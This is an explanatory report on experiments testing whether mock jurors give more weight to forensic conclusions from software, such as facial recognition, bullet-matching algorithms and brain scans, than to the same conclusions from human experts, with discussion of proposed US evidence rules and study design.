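# Do mock jurors trust a machine's conclusion more than a human expert's?

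## What is being compared, and how an experiment tests it

Criminal courts increasingly hear conclusions that software produced or helped to produce, such as that two photographs show the same face, that a bullet came from a certain gun, or that a prisoner is likely to turn violent after release. Human experts have long given evidence on the same questions. Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments to test whether people deciding a case give the same conclusion more weight when it comes from software, more when it comes from an expert, or equal weight.

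An experiment could use an invented burglary trial in which a camera above a shop's till recorded a man's face and the police have the defendant's licence photograph. In one version, a forensic examiner testifies that she compared the two images and concluded that they show the same man. In the other, the jury hears that a facial recognition program compared them and returned the same conclusion. Everything else is the same, including the alibi from the defendant's brother and the lawyers' closing speeches. If several hundred people each read one version, chosen at random, and clearly more of those who read about the program vote to convict, the difference has to come from the source of the match, because nothing else varied.

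The fact-finder is the person or group that decides what happened in a case, which may be a jury, a judge or a mixed panel. Most of the people in these experiments are mock jurors, research participants who read or watch a trial and give a verdict or a rating with no real consequences. The comparator is the human source compared with the machine. In the burglary it is an examiner, but it can also be a clinician, a judge or an eyewitness, and the choice matters a good deal. "Machine" here covers both facial recognition software and actuarial prediction, a forecast calculated by a fixed statistical rule from recorded facts about a person, which needs only a scoring sheet. The comparator for an actuarial prediction is usually clinical opinion, the forecast that a psychologist or psychiatrist reaches by professional judgement.

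### How a machine's conclusion reaches a jury

A program cannot testify, so a person usually presents its conclusion in court, and people have often shaped that conclusion beforehand. For example, forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software when a DNA sample is too complex to interpret by hand, such as one with degraded traces from several people. Jin and Salehi (2024) describe the steps in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*. An analyst prepares the crime-scene sample and the defendant's profile, enters an estimate of how many people contributed, and picks two hypotheses for the program to compare, such as "the defendant and two unknown people" against "three unknown people". The program then returns a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratio goes into a report, which the prosecution may offer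 at trial.

Facial recognition involves at least as much human choice. NACDL's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a comment from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, lists the steps: someone selects the photograph of the unknown person, chooses a database and perhaps edits the image, an algorithm compares the faces, and a person reviews the results. Many American police departments treat the result as a lead, not as evidence. Public defenders told Jin and Salehi that a detective then tends to put the suspect's picture among five others and show all six to a witness. If the witness picks the suspect, the jury hears about an eyewitness identification, and the software may never come up. Inquest recounts the New Jersey case of Nijeer Parks, in which a database search on a fake ID pointed to Parks. The lead detective showed his photograph to an eyewitness, who confirmed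 it, and Parks spent ten days in jail. An experiment that tells jurors directly about a facial recognition match therefore tests a situation that police practice often keeps out of American courtrooms.

US law is clearest when an expert testifies. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any AI tool the expert used. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes two ways a party without an expert can avoid Rule 702: offer the output directly, with a certificate that it is authentic, or offer it through a lay witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. According to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no American evidence rule squarely stops a police officer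 from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the Rule 702 standards to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, 3 gave unqualified support, 27 supported the rule with revisions and 27 opposed it. Bellin wrote in October 2026 that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the published text, but the committee has a redraft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system to the judge. In May 2026 the committee put off any decision until it had heard from technologists and trial lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI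 Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as edging towards shelving the project.

In its note to the redraft, the committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error, and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning helps only if jurors would otherwise make that assumption, and the experiments bear directly on whether they would.

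### Two opposite predictions

One prediction is that jurors will show automation bias, which means following a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, including when it is wrong. The rival prediction is algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm less weight than a human source that is no more accurate. In experiments outside the law, psychologists have sometimes found aversion and sometimes algorithm appreciation, where people give advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person.

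Automation bias and algorithm appreciation are different. Automation bias means trusting a program more than its accuracy warrants. A juror who believes a program that is wrong half the time shows automation bias, even if the same juror would have believed an equally inaccurate human examiner just as readily. Algorithm appreciation means trusting a conclusion more when it is attributed to a program than when it is attributed to a human expert. This may be good reasoning if programs of that kind really are more accurate. Lawyers who worry about "undue weight" usually have both in mind.

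Lawyers mostly worry that jurors will trust the machine too much. NACDL argues that when no expert explains the limits of a computer's output, fact-finders are more likely to accept it as absolute fact than they are with other evidence. It cites the journalist Meredith Broussard, who says people have come to expect computers to be right and blame the user when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but NACDL supports it with books about technology and society, not with any test on jurors. Other litigators have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The rules committee is concerned instead that a lawyer can show jurors the weaknesses in a human expert's opinion through cross-examination but has no equivalent way to attack a printout.

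Between December 2022 and August 2023, Jin and Salehi interviewed 13 public defenders, who are lawyers paid by the state to represent defendants who can't afford one, and four technical or legal specialists who work with them. The interviewees said that judges and jurors rarely question forensic software. One defender with more than ten years' experience said that "A machine doesn't have feelings", so people take its decision to be reliable. Another said that judges and jurors believe technology is magic. A technology law expert said that when jurors hear a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion, they can't picture the number but know it is big, and it sounds like certainty. Some interviewees also worried that a juror who hears a very small error rate, such as 0.001%, may give it no thought.

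These accounts deserve some weight because they come from experienced people describing what they have seen. But they all work for the defence. Jin and Salehi recruited them through a defence lawyers' mailing list and through introductions, spoke to no jurors, judges or prosecutors, and caution against treating the group as typical of defenders across the country. Trial lawyers also see the verdict but not the reasoning behind it.

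The lack of a comparator is a larger problem with the interviews, and a perfect sample would not fix it. Many of the examples concern DNA. When a defender imagines a juror saying that television taught them DNA is the answer, that juror is deferring to DNA, and might defer just as much if an analyst had done every calculation by hand. Some interviewees thought that judges were deferring to the police and prosecutors who use the software, which is also different from trusting a machine. Nobody in the study could report how the same jurors would have treated the same match from a human examiner, because real jurors don't hear the same case both ways.

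The same facts that alarm the lawyers could also produce algorithm aversion. The lawyers infer that a program's result will go unchallenged because nobody can cross-examine it, but a juror could instead decide that a source unable to answer questions deserves less belief. A human examiner, by contrast, swears an oath, explains what she looked for in the images, admits where she was unsure and has a reputation to lose. A juror who cannot follow a likelihood ratio might treat it as certain, as the interviewees fear, or might set it aside and believe the witness who made sense. Argument alone does not settle which reaction is more common.

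### Changing only the source

Experiments test this with a source manipulation, which keeps the finding identical and varies only who or what is said to have produced it, as in the burglary trial above. Researchers write a single case summary or record a single mock trial, then change only the few sentences that say who or what made the match. They assign participants to versions at random, so that any tendency to convict or general fondness for technology is spread evenly across the groups. Each participant usually sees only one version, because someone who saw both would guess the purpose and might answer to suit it. Careful researchers also ask participants afterwards who or what made the match, since a mock juror who never noticed that it was a program can't have reacted to that.

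Mock jurors may give the same finding different weight because they assume one source is more accurate. They may suppose, for example, that a program that reports a match errs once in a thousand cases, while an examiner who reports one errs once in twenty. Giving the program more weight would then be a sensible response to that belief, and the experiment would show algorithm appreciation without showing any bias. Researchers can deal with this in two ways. They can state the same error rate for both sources, so that jurors don't have to guess. Or they can make the machine's finding wrong in some versions, include other evidence that shows it is wrong, and count how many jurors follow it anyway. Only designs with a benchmark of this kind can show automation bias in the full sense.

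Studies differ in what they measure. The verdict is the outcome courts care about, but it can miss a large change in a juror's belief. Suppose a mock juror will convict only when at least 90% sure. If a match moves this person from 60% to 80%, the verdict is still "not guilty". Many experiments therefore also ask participants to estimate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, which captures such a change. A third measure is the credibility rating, in which participants score how reliable, competent or convincing they found the source.

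Credibility ratings measure stated trust, which is how trustworthy people say a source is. Verdicts and estimates of guilt come closer to measuring behavioural trust, which is how far people's decisions move towards the source's conclusion. Mock jurors may rate an algorithm as less trustworthy than an expert but convict just as readily on its evidence, so a study that reports only ratings can't answer the more important question of how much the source influences their decisions.

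The most direct measure of behavioural trust is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a mock juror first puts the chance of guilt at 40%, then receives advice that it is 80%, and settles on 60%. The juror has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. The formula can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 78%, advice of 80% and a final answer of 74%, the weight is −2, even though the juror moved only 4 points. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined. Researchers commonly cap or drop such values. The measure also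 needs advice in the same units as the answer, so it suits a recommended sentence or a predicted risk but not a facial match, which is not itself a probability of guilt. Experiments on forensic evidence therefore mostly rely on verdicts and ratings.

All the rating measures are vulnerable to scale compression, in which ratings crowd at one end of the scale and hide real differences between conditions. Verdicts have the same problem in a one-sided case. If 96% of mock jurors convict when the examiner reports the match, having the program report it can raise the conviction rate by at most 4 percentage points, even if jurors trust the program much more.

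### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The question "Do jurors trust AI evidence more?" can mean at least three things, and each needs a separate answer.

In the comparison this report addresses, a program replaces the human examiner as the source of the conclusion. A person is usually still involved, because somebody has to tell the jury what the program found. A well-designed experiment has the same neutral witness, or the same written report, present the conclusion in both versions. If the examiner testifies in person but the program's conclusion appears only in a document, mock jurors are also comparing live testimony with a written statement.

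In other experiments, an expert testifies in both versions, but in one she adds that an algorithm helped her or agreed with her. This is closer to what happens under Rule 702, so it has practical value. But a higher conviction rate in the version with the algorithm has several possible explanations. Two sources that agree are better evidence than one, and a juror can think so without trusting machines more than people. Using software may also make the expert look thorough. It could instead make her look like someone who lets a computer do the thinking, which would lower the conviction rate and reflect jurors' opinion of the expert more than their opinion of the algorithm.

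A third group of studies compares the machine with a lay eyewitness. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, a project at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, participants read a trial transcript in which the main evidence is an eyewitness, facial recognition or physical evidence unrelated to faces, and then give a verdict. This comparison is useful because a facial recognition lead often turns into an eyewitness identification. But an eyewitness is not an expert, and compares a face with a memory, while the program compares one image with another. Mock jurors could rank a program above an eyewitness and still rank it below a trained examiner looking at the same two images.

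### How many mock jurors it takes

Whether two experiments really disagree also depends on their size. Suppose that the invented burglary study has 100 mock jurors in each group, and that 62% convict when the program made the match and 54% when the examiner did. That 8-point gap would matter a great deal to a defendant, but some or all of it could be due to chance, because jurors are assigned to groups at random. For conviction rates *p* and *q* and *n* people per group, the standard error of the gap is √([*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ *n*), which here is about 7 points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, or about 14 points either way, so the true conviction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points higher with the program to 6 points higher with the examiner.

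A researcher with these figures would report no significant difference, but that isn't evidence that jurors treat the two sources alike. The data fit a strong preference for the machine about as well as they fit no preference. Detecting a true gap of 8 points in four out of five repetitions of the experiment (80% power) takes roughly 590 people per group. With 100 per group, the chance of detecting it is about one in five. Significant results from small studies can also be misleading. With 100 per group, only an observed gap of about 14 points or more counts as significant, so if the true gap is 8, every significant result in favour of the program exaggerates it.

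Detecting an effect on ratings takes fewer people than detecting one on verdicts. If estimates of guilt on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, which would not be unusual, detecting an 8-point difference between the group averages with the same 80% power takes about 150 people per group. A study of moderate size can therefore find a clear effect on estimated guilt and none on verdicts, even when the source of the match influenced both.

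## Fingerprints and other forensic matches: the technology or the examiner

When police recover a fingerprint from a crime scene, an examiner often starts by entering it into an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which searches a database of known prints and returns the most similar ones in ranked order. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* explains that the examiner then decides which of them, if any, matches. Jurors therefore hear about the match from a person who used a machine. They might believe it because they trust the software, because they trust the examiner, or because they already think fingerprints are reliable.

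### Better equipment or a better examiner

Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, tested whether the equipment or the person matters more. They varied three features of a forensic scientist's testimony: how sophisticated the technology was, how experienced the examiner was, and whether anyone had scientifically tested the method. Each feature had two levels, and every combination was used, making eight versions of a trial in which a human examiner always reported the match.

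In the first experiment, adults from the general public read a short case summary online. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, which quotes the paper at length, describes the two cases as a sexual assault with bitemark evidence and an attempted murder with fingerprint evidence. Each summary was about 700 words long and included the examiner's testimony and cross-examination. Participants judged how strong the forensic evidence was and whether the defendant was guilty.

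The results were similar for bitemarks and fingerprints. Participants thought the evidence was stronger when a highly experienced examiner presented it, and the examiner's experience also affected their judgments of guilt. Scientific testing made the evidence seem stronger but did not change judgments of guilt. The sophistication of the technology had no effect. Most participants voted to acquit in every version, so their responses may have had less room to vary. But that can't easily explain why technology had no effect, because the examiner's experience affected the same measures.

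The second experiment was much closer to a real trial. The researchers expanded the fingerprint case into a transcript of about 7,500 words and filmed eight versions of it. According to Luther's *Demystifying the Thoughts of a Juror during Expert Testimony*, law teachers with trial experience played the lawyers in a mock courtroom at Arizona State University, and a forensic science expert played the key witness. The participants, who were actual jurors or adults eligible for jury service, watched in groups of six to eight. They filled in a questionnaire, deliberated towards a unanimous verdict and then filled in a second questionnaire.

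Jurors again gave the fingerprint evidence more weight when the examiner had more experience. Technology again had no effect, and scientific testing no longer had one. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018), a summary for the US National Institute of Justice, which supported the research, reports that this time the examiner's experience did not seem to change the verdict. Nearly one juror in five switched verdict during deliberation, almost always from guilty to not guilty, but jurors' opinions of the evidence hardly changed.

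The simulation could miss a modest effect of technology on verdicts. Luther counts 876 jurors and 32 videos for the whole project, which included two further experiments. If each video drew a similar audience, about 220 people watched these eight, and about 110 heard about each level of technology. With a conviction rate near half, a difference in verdicts between groups of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and more once jurors have influenced one another in the jury room. The ratings are better evidence because they are more sensitive, and technology did not affect them in either experiment.

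Koehler and colleagues changed several parts of the examiner's background at once to make the witness seem either very experienced or very inexperienced, and they caution that they cannot tell which part mattered. A change that large might outweigh a change of equipment whatever jurors think of technology in general, so the result does not show that experience always matters more than equipment.

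Still, the result is evidence against the simplest version of the lawyers' fear, that advanced technology dazzles jurors. It is weaker evidence about how jurors would treat a match made without an examiner. Koehler and colleagues suggest that jurors who cannot assess a technique judge its quality by the examiner's experience. A program has no such experience, so jurors who rely on that cue might give it less weight than a veteran examiner but more than a beginner. If so, whether jurors trusted the machine or the expert more would depend on which expert the researchers chose.

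Experience is also a poor cue to accuracy. In *Communicating Forensic Science*, the final report on the wider project, Schweitzer (2015) points out that no evidence shows that more experienced forensic scientists are more accurate. Jurors who defer to a veteran examiner may be trusting that person too much, as lawyers expect them to do with machines.

### How much an examiner's match counts

The weight jurors give an examiner's match is a useful baseline for judging whether they would give a program's match more. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock robbery trial in one of five versions. One group heard no fingerprint evidence, and another heard the prosecution's examiner identify the print as the defendant's. The other three groups heard both the examiner and a defence expert. Depending on the group, the defence expert explained the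 general risk of error in fingerprint comparison, testified that this print was too poor to compare, or testified that it could not be the defendant's.

All participants first said whether they thought it worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. The figures below come from CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the American forensic statistics centre that funded the study. The last three columns give participants' average estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how likely the defendant was to have committed the robbery.

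| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict | Estimate: both errors equally bad | Estimate: false convictions worse | Estimate: false acquittals worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Prosecution examiner only | 76% | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| Examiner, then general risk of error | 58% | 68% | 60% | 73% |
| Examiner, then "print too poor to compare" | 38% | 54% | 55% | 69% |
| Examiner, then "not the defendant's print" | 32% | 53% | 48% | 52% |

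The examiner's testimony raised the conviction rate by 52 points, but estimates of likelihood rose by only 24 to 34 points. This makes sense if many people began somewhat below the level of certainty they needed to convict, and the fingerprint took them past it. The group with no fingerprint evidence was the only one with more people worried about false convictions than about false acquittals. This may have lowered its conviction rate a little, but hardly enough to matter next to 52 points.

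The conviction rate in this robbery case was 76%, so replacing the examiner with a program could raise it by at most 24 points but could lower it by 52 before the match stopped affecting verdicts. An experiment built on this case would therefore have more room to show algorithm aversion than algorithm appreciation.

Conviction rates among mock jurors who heard the second or third defence expert stayed 14 and 8 points, respectively, above the rate with no fingerprint evidence, so Mitchell's statement to CSAFE that these experts "completely neutralized" the evidence is slightly too strong. With roughly 340 people per group, even the 8-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Some mock jurors seem to have kept giving weight to the match after another expert flatly contradicted it.

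Part of that weight comes from the reputation fingerprints had long before the trial. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports that an FBI manual described them as infallible in 1985, and that the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit told a television programme in 2003 that the probability of error was 0%. A few months later, the FBI had to admit that its top examiners had matched a print from the Madrid train bombings investigation to the wrong person. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, found that laypeople widely agree that fingerprints are unique and that identifications from them are reliable.

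In the same paper, Garrett and Mitchell tested whether the wording of a match matters. Simply saying that the prints matched often carried as much weight as testimony that the risk of error was infinitesimal. This is relevant to a worry from Jin and Salehi's interviews that a juror will take an astronomical number from a computer as certainty. For fingerprints, a claim of near-certainty adds little, probably because jurors already take "match" to mean near-certain. A number might have more effect for a technique jurors know less about.

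Admitting that a match could be wrong had a larger effect. In Garrett and Mitchell's studies, participants gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted this, though describing the method of comparison made the drop smaller. But according to Martin and Moore, Schweitzer's project found that an expert's concession about errors made fingerprint analysis more credible and bitemark analysis less valuable.

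Luther describes the concession in Schweitzer's trials as a general remark that forensic identifications may be mistaken, while Garrett and Mitchell's participants learned that the specific identification in their case could be. Jurors may take a general admission as a sign of honesty, which would help an expert whose technique they already trust. If so, a program's printed error rate might not have the same effect, though neither team tested that.

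The American rules committee worries that lawyers cannot cross-examine a printout. How much the defence loses depends on how well cross-examination works on human experts, and the results on that are mixed. Garrett and Mitchell found that when an expert admitted that an error was possible, participants gave a fingerprint match less weight, whether the admission came in direct testimony or in cross-examination. But they also describe earlier experiments on hair and shoeprint comparison in which lawyers exposed weaknesses through cross-examination and it made no difference to participants.

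Juries in real cases have trusted fingerprint evidence both too much and too little. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* describes Stephan Cowans, whom a jury convicted on a mistaken fingerprint identification, and who said he would have voted to convict if he had been on the jury. The same paper describes innocent defendants whom juries convicted even though the fingerprint evidence pointed away from them. Exonerations are by definition cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often jurors misjudge a print, but they do show that jurors do not always accept a human examiner's conclusion.

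### Fingerprints against an unfamiliar technique

In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) varied the type of forensic match but always used a human expert. They recruited 897 laypeople through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to read about a convenience store robbery in which only one piece of evidence linked the defendant to the crime. That evidence was a fingerprint for some participants and a voice comparison, a much less familiar technique, for others. According to CSAFE, the expert either declared a match outright or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions included an error rate for only some participants.

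When a human expert reported the match in the same robbery, the odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high for the fingerprint as for the voice. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of participants had convicted on the voice, for instance, odds seven times as high would mean that about 64% convicted on the fingerprint, roughly three times the share.

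Garrett and colleagues had predicted a gap between fingerprint and voice matches because people are more familiar with fingerprints. The result fits that prediction, but fingerprints and voices differ in other ways too. Most people have mistaken one caller for another on the phone, or heard a good impression of a politician. They may distrust voice matches because they know a lot about voices, not because the technique is new to them. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experimenter would have to make the technique well known to some participants without changing how accurate they think it is.

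The effect of the error rate suggests that fingerprint evidence persuades jurors largely because they assume it is accurate. Being told about errors cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two thirds among people who heard fingerprint evidence, but did not have this effect among those who heard voice evidence. People who already doubt voice comparison have less to learn from an error rate than people who think fingerprints never fail. Garrett and colleagues conclude that jurors weigh forensic evidence according to their prior views of its reliability. Those views may well come from familiarity, after a century of police work and decades of crime drama, but familiarity would then affect verdicts by making the evidence seem accurate.

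Hearing the error rate made jurors less likely to vote guilty when the fingerprint expert declared a match, but not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio. Perhaps jurors had already understood from the ratio that the match was uncertain, so the judge's instruction added nothing new.

CSAFE concludes that jurors don't trust new techniques even when those techniques are more reliable. That goes beyond the experiment, which did not include a new technique with a better record than fingerprints. The experiment does show that a novel technique can start at a disadvantage. A fingerprint program would be new software applied to evidence with an excellent reputation, and jurors might judge it by its novelty or by that reputation.

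### A brain scan, a polygraph and a thermal camera

Koehler and colleagues found no benefit from sophisticated technology, but an earlier experiment had found a large one. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes gave 330 people a written summary of a murder trial (*The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making*, 2011). According to Jarrett, the participants were undergraduates at Colorado State University, and the defendant was accused of killing his estranged wife and her lover (*Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, 2011).

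In some versions, lie-detection evidence indicated that the defendant was lying when he denied the killings. The evidence came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity; a polygraph, which records bodily responses; or a thermal camera, which measures changes in facial temperature. A control group read no lie-detection evidence.

With the brain scan, 76% of participants considered the defendant guilty, against 47 to 53% in the other versions. The polygraph and the thermal camera did little or nothing to increase guilty verdicts, although each supposedly showed the same lie. McCabe and colleagues also wrote a version in which the brain scan's validity was challenged during cross-examination, and guilty verdicts fell to the level of the control group. If mock jurors had simply deferred to machines, the other two instruments should also have increased guilty verdicts, and a few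 doubts about the scanner should not have removed its whole effect.

This is a test of one technology against another, as the wording of the evidence shows. *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making* (Smethurst, Wilson and Collins, 2015) reused McCabe's case summary and printed the key passages. The same witness, Dr Ronald Tinsworth, reports either the scan or the polygraph. In both versions he says that activity increased when the defendant denied the killings, and each passage includes the statement that similar increases occur when people lie. The scanner and the polygraph only take measurements, and a human expert connects those measurements to lying.

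Nobody in McCabe's experiment read about an expert who worked without an instrument, so the 76% cannot show whether the scanner was more persuasive than human judgment or only more persuasive than the polygraph. To compare machine with expert, one version of the case could have a psychologist watch a recording of the interrogation and conclude from experience that the defendant was lying, and another could have software analyse the same recording and reach the same conclusion.

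Even as a comparison of technologies, the result has more than one explanation. Many people have heard that polygraphs are unreliable, and a student who expected the scanner to be more accurate had a reason to give it more weight. Also, in the text that Smethurst and colleagues printed, only the passage about the scan refers to a picture beside it, and a picture of a brain may persuade people by itself.

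Smethurst and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but with only 32 students at Teesside University in England. Before discussing the case, 33% of those who read about the brain scan voted guilty, compared with 64% for the polygraph and 44% with no lie detection, and those differences could easily be due to chance. After the students deliberated in groups of two to six, the corresponding figures for group verdicts were 17%, 73% and 22%, a difference the researchers report as significant.

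That significance is doubtful. The test counted 32 separate people, but everyone in a group shared one verdict, so there were far fewer independent decisions. The 17% corresponds to about two people, who could have been a single two-person jury. The researchers call the study a pilot, and it is too small to overturn McCabe's result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on one experiment with students.

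Koehler's and McCabe's results can be reconciled. A more sophisticated way of comparing fingerprints still produces a fingerprint match, which jurors were already inclined to believe, whereas replacing a polygraph with a brain scan changes what is measured. According to Smethurst's paper, McCabe and colleagues suggested that a scan offers a more explicit link between biology and behaviour. On that reading, technology influences jurors much more when it changes what they think the evidence is than when it only improves the tools behind evidence they already accept.

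### The fingerprint experiment that is missing

Searches of the web and research databases found no experiment that attributed the same fingerprint match to software in one version and to a human examiner in another. The closest study of forensic matching, *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), used a bullet comparison and added an algorithm to the examiner's testimony rather than replacing the examiner.

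Forensic practice may explain the gap. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, sort the use of algorithms into six levels, from no influence on the conclusion (Level 0) to complete influence (Level 5). At Levels 1 and 2, an examiner forms an opinion first and then uses the algorithm as a check, while from Level 3 upwards the algorithm is the main basis for the conclusion. They placed forensic science as it was then at Level 0 and described examiners as reluctant to move beyond it. Researchers had little reason to ask how jurors would treat a Level 5 fingerprint match if no laboratory was offering one.

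The missing experiment would compare Level 0 with Level 5. Participants would watch a robbery trial in which a laboratory manager, who took no part in the comparison, reports that a print on the till is the defendant's. In one version, she says that an examiner compared the prints by eye. In the other, she says that a program compared them and nobody reviewed the result. A control group would hear no fingerprint evidence, so that the researchers could measure how much weight participants gave each match as well as the difference between the two.

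Since jurors give more weight to an experienced examiner, the experiment should include both a veteran and a beginner. Neither should start from a ranked AFIS list, because an examiner who does is not fully independent of the software. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes how researchers shuffled such lists before giving them to examiners and found that the order affected how long they spent on each print. The rest of the case should be weak enough that about half of the participants convict.

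Half of the participants in each version should hear the same error rate for the program and the examiner, to show whether any preference depends on assumed accuracy. The researchers could look for automation bias by adding a version in which hospital records show that the defendant was in surgery during the robbery.

Such an experiment would need about 4,720 people, or 1,180 in each of four groups, to detect whether stating an error rate changes the gap in verdicts between the program and one kind of examiner by 8 points. That is nearly three times as many people as Mitchell and Garrett recruited. If the researchers used estimates of guilt from 0 to 100 instead, with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,200 people in all would be enough.

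## Experts who say they used an algorithm

An expert who reports a match may add that an algorithm supports it. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rachel Rogers and Susan VanderPlas, statisticians at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, tested how this affects mock jurors, using a bullet comparison. They compared an examiner alone with an examiner whose conclusion an algorithm supported, so they did not test whether jurors would believe the algorithm over the expert.

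### How software compares two bullets

The inside of a gun barrel has spiral grooves, with raised strips called lands between them. The lands scratch the sides of a passing bullet, and firearms examiners believe these scratches can identify the barrel. An examiner views two bullets side by side under a comparison microscope. If the marks are similar enough, the examiner reports an identification, meaning that the same gun fired both. If they differ enough, the examiner reports an elimination. Anything in between is inconclusive. No fixed threshold sets how similar or different the marks must be.

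The algorithm in the experiment, which Hare and colleagues published in 2017, turns this judgment into a calculation. A scanner makes a 3D image of each land mark, the strip of scratches one land left on the bullet. The software takes a cross-section through the strip, trims the edges and smooths the result twice, which leaves a line of peaks and dips called a signature. It then measures several kinds of resemblance between two signatures. A random forest, a statistical model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, turns these measurements into a match score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the two marks look more like marks from the same barrel.

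Nobody knows beforehand which mark on one bullet corresponds to which mark on the other, so the software scores how well every possible pair matches. With six marks on each bullet, that gives a grid of 36 scores. If the first mark on one bullet corresponds to the third on the other, the second should correspond to the fourth, and so on around the bullet. Bullets from the same gun therefore tend to produce a diagonal line of high scores. The software averages the scores along the best diagonal to get a single score for the two bullets.

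In the mock trial, the score was 0.989 when the bullets matched, 0.34 when the comparison was inconclusive and 0.034 when they came from different guns. The score measures how closely two bullets resemble each other, so 0.989 does not mean a 98.9% chance that one gun fired both. A court would also need to know how often bullets from different guns score that high. Researchers can find out by running the software on bullets whose origin they already know, as VanderPlas and colleagues did in 2020 with gun models that were not in the algorithm's training data.

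### An examiner with and without the algorithm

Rogers and VanderPlas recruited American adults through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them to confirm that they were eligible for jury service. The analysis covers the 569 who passed both attention checks. Each read a trial transcript alone, without deliberating, and most finished the study in about 20 minutes or less. The defendant, Richard Cole, was accused of an attempted robbery at a convenience store, and the only evidence against him was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in a car.

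The transcript had 12 versions, which varied in whether the examiner reported an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result, whether the testimony included the algorithm, and whether it included pictures. Between 32 and 55 people read each version. 259 participants read about the algorithm and 310 did not.

In the versions with the algorithm, participants read the same examiner's testimony as everyone else, and then the examiner described being trained to use the software, gave its score and explained how the score supported the conclusion. The algorithm always agreed with the examiner. Another witness, who had helped develop the algorithm, described how it worked and what its limitations were. Rogers and VanderPlas included this witness because companies sent similar witnesses to court when DNA software was new.

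Participants who read about the algorithm also read longer testimony, which included a second expert and described some limitations. The wording of the match differed too. The examiner said that the two bullets "were fired from the same barrel", while in the testimony about the score they "most likely" were. Some of these changes could make the case more convincing and others less, so even a precise finding of no overall difference could be the result of opposing effects cancelling out.

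A second human examiner would be a better comparison. If one group of mock jurors read that a colleague had independently confirmed the match and another read that an algorithm had, both groups would have a second opinion, and any difference between them would be due to the source of that opinion.

### Ratings that had little room to rise

Participants rated the evidence and the witnesses on seven-point scales, such as "extremely unreliable" to "extremely reliable". Almost everyone chose one of the top two answers.

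| What participants rated | Number of participants | Chose one of the top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the examiner | 569 | 94% |
| Reliability of the examiner's comparison | 569 | 89% |
| How scientific the examiner's comparison was | 569 | 86% |
| Reliability of firearm evidence in general | 569 | 86% |
| Credibility of the algorithm's developer | 259 | 97% |

Participants used the seven-point scale almost as if it had only two points, an effect called scale compression. Rogers and VanderPlas judged that standard statistical models would not suit ratings that varied so little, so they compared the groups with graphs. They saw no clear difference in ratings of credibility, reliability or scientific quality between participants who read about the algorithm and those who did not.

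Despite that result, the algorithm may have affected participants' trust. Someone who would have called the examiner "extremely reliable" without the algorithm could not give a higher rating with it. Others may have become more confident, but not by enough to move from "moderately" to "extremely". If most participants fell into one of these two groups, their trust could have risen considerably while the ratings barely changed.

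The groups were also too small to rule out modest effects. About 40% of participants called firearm evidence in general "extremely reliable". With 310 people in one group and 259 in the other, that share would have to differ by about 8 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the graphs, participants who read about the algorithm were slightly less likely to choose this top answer, which could reflect a small loss of trust or just chance.

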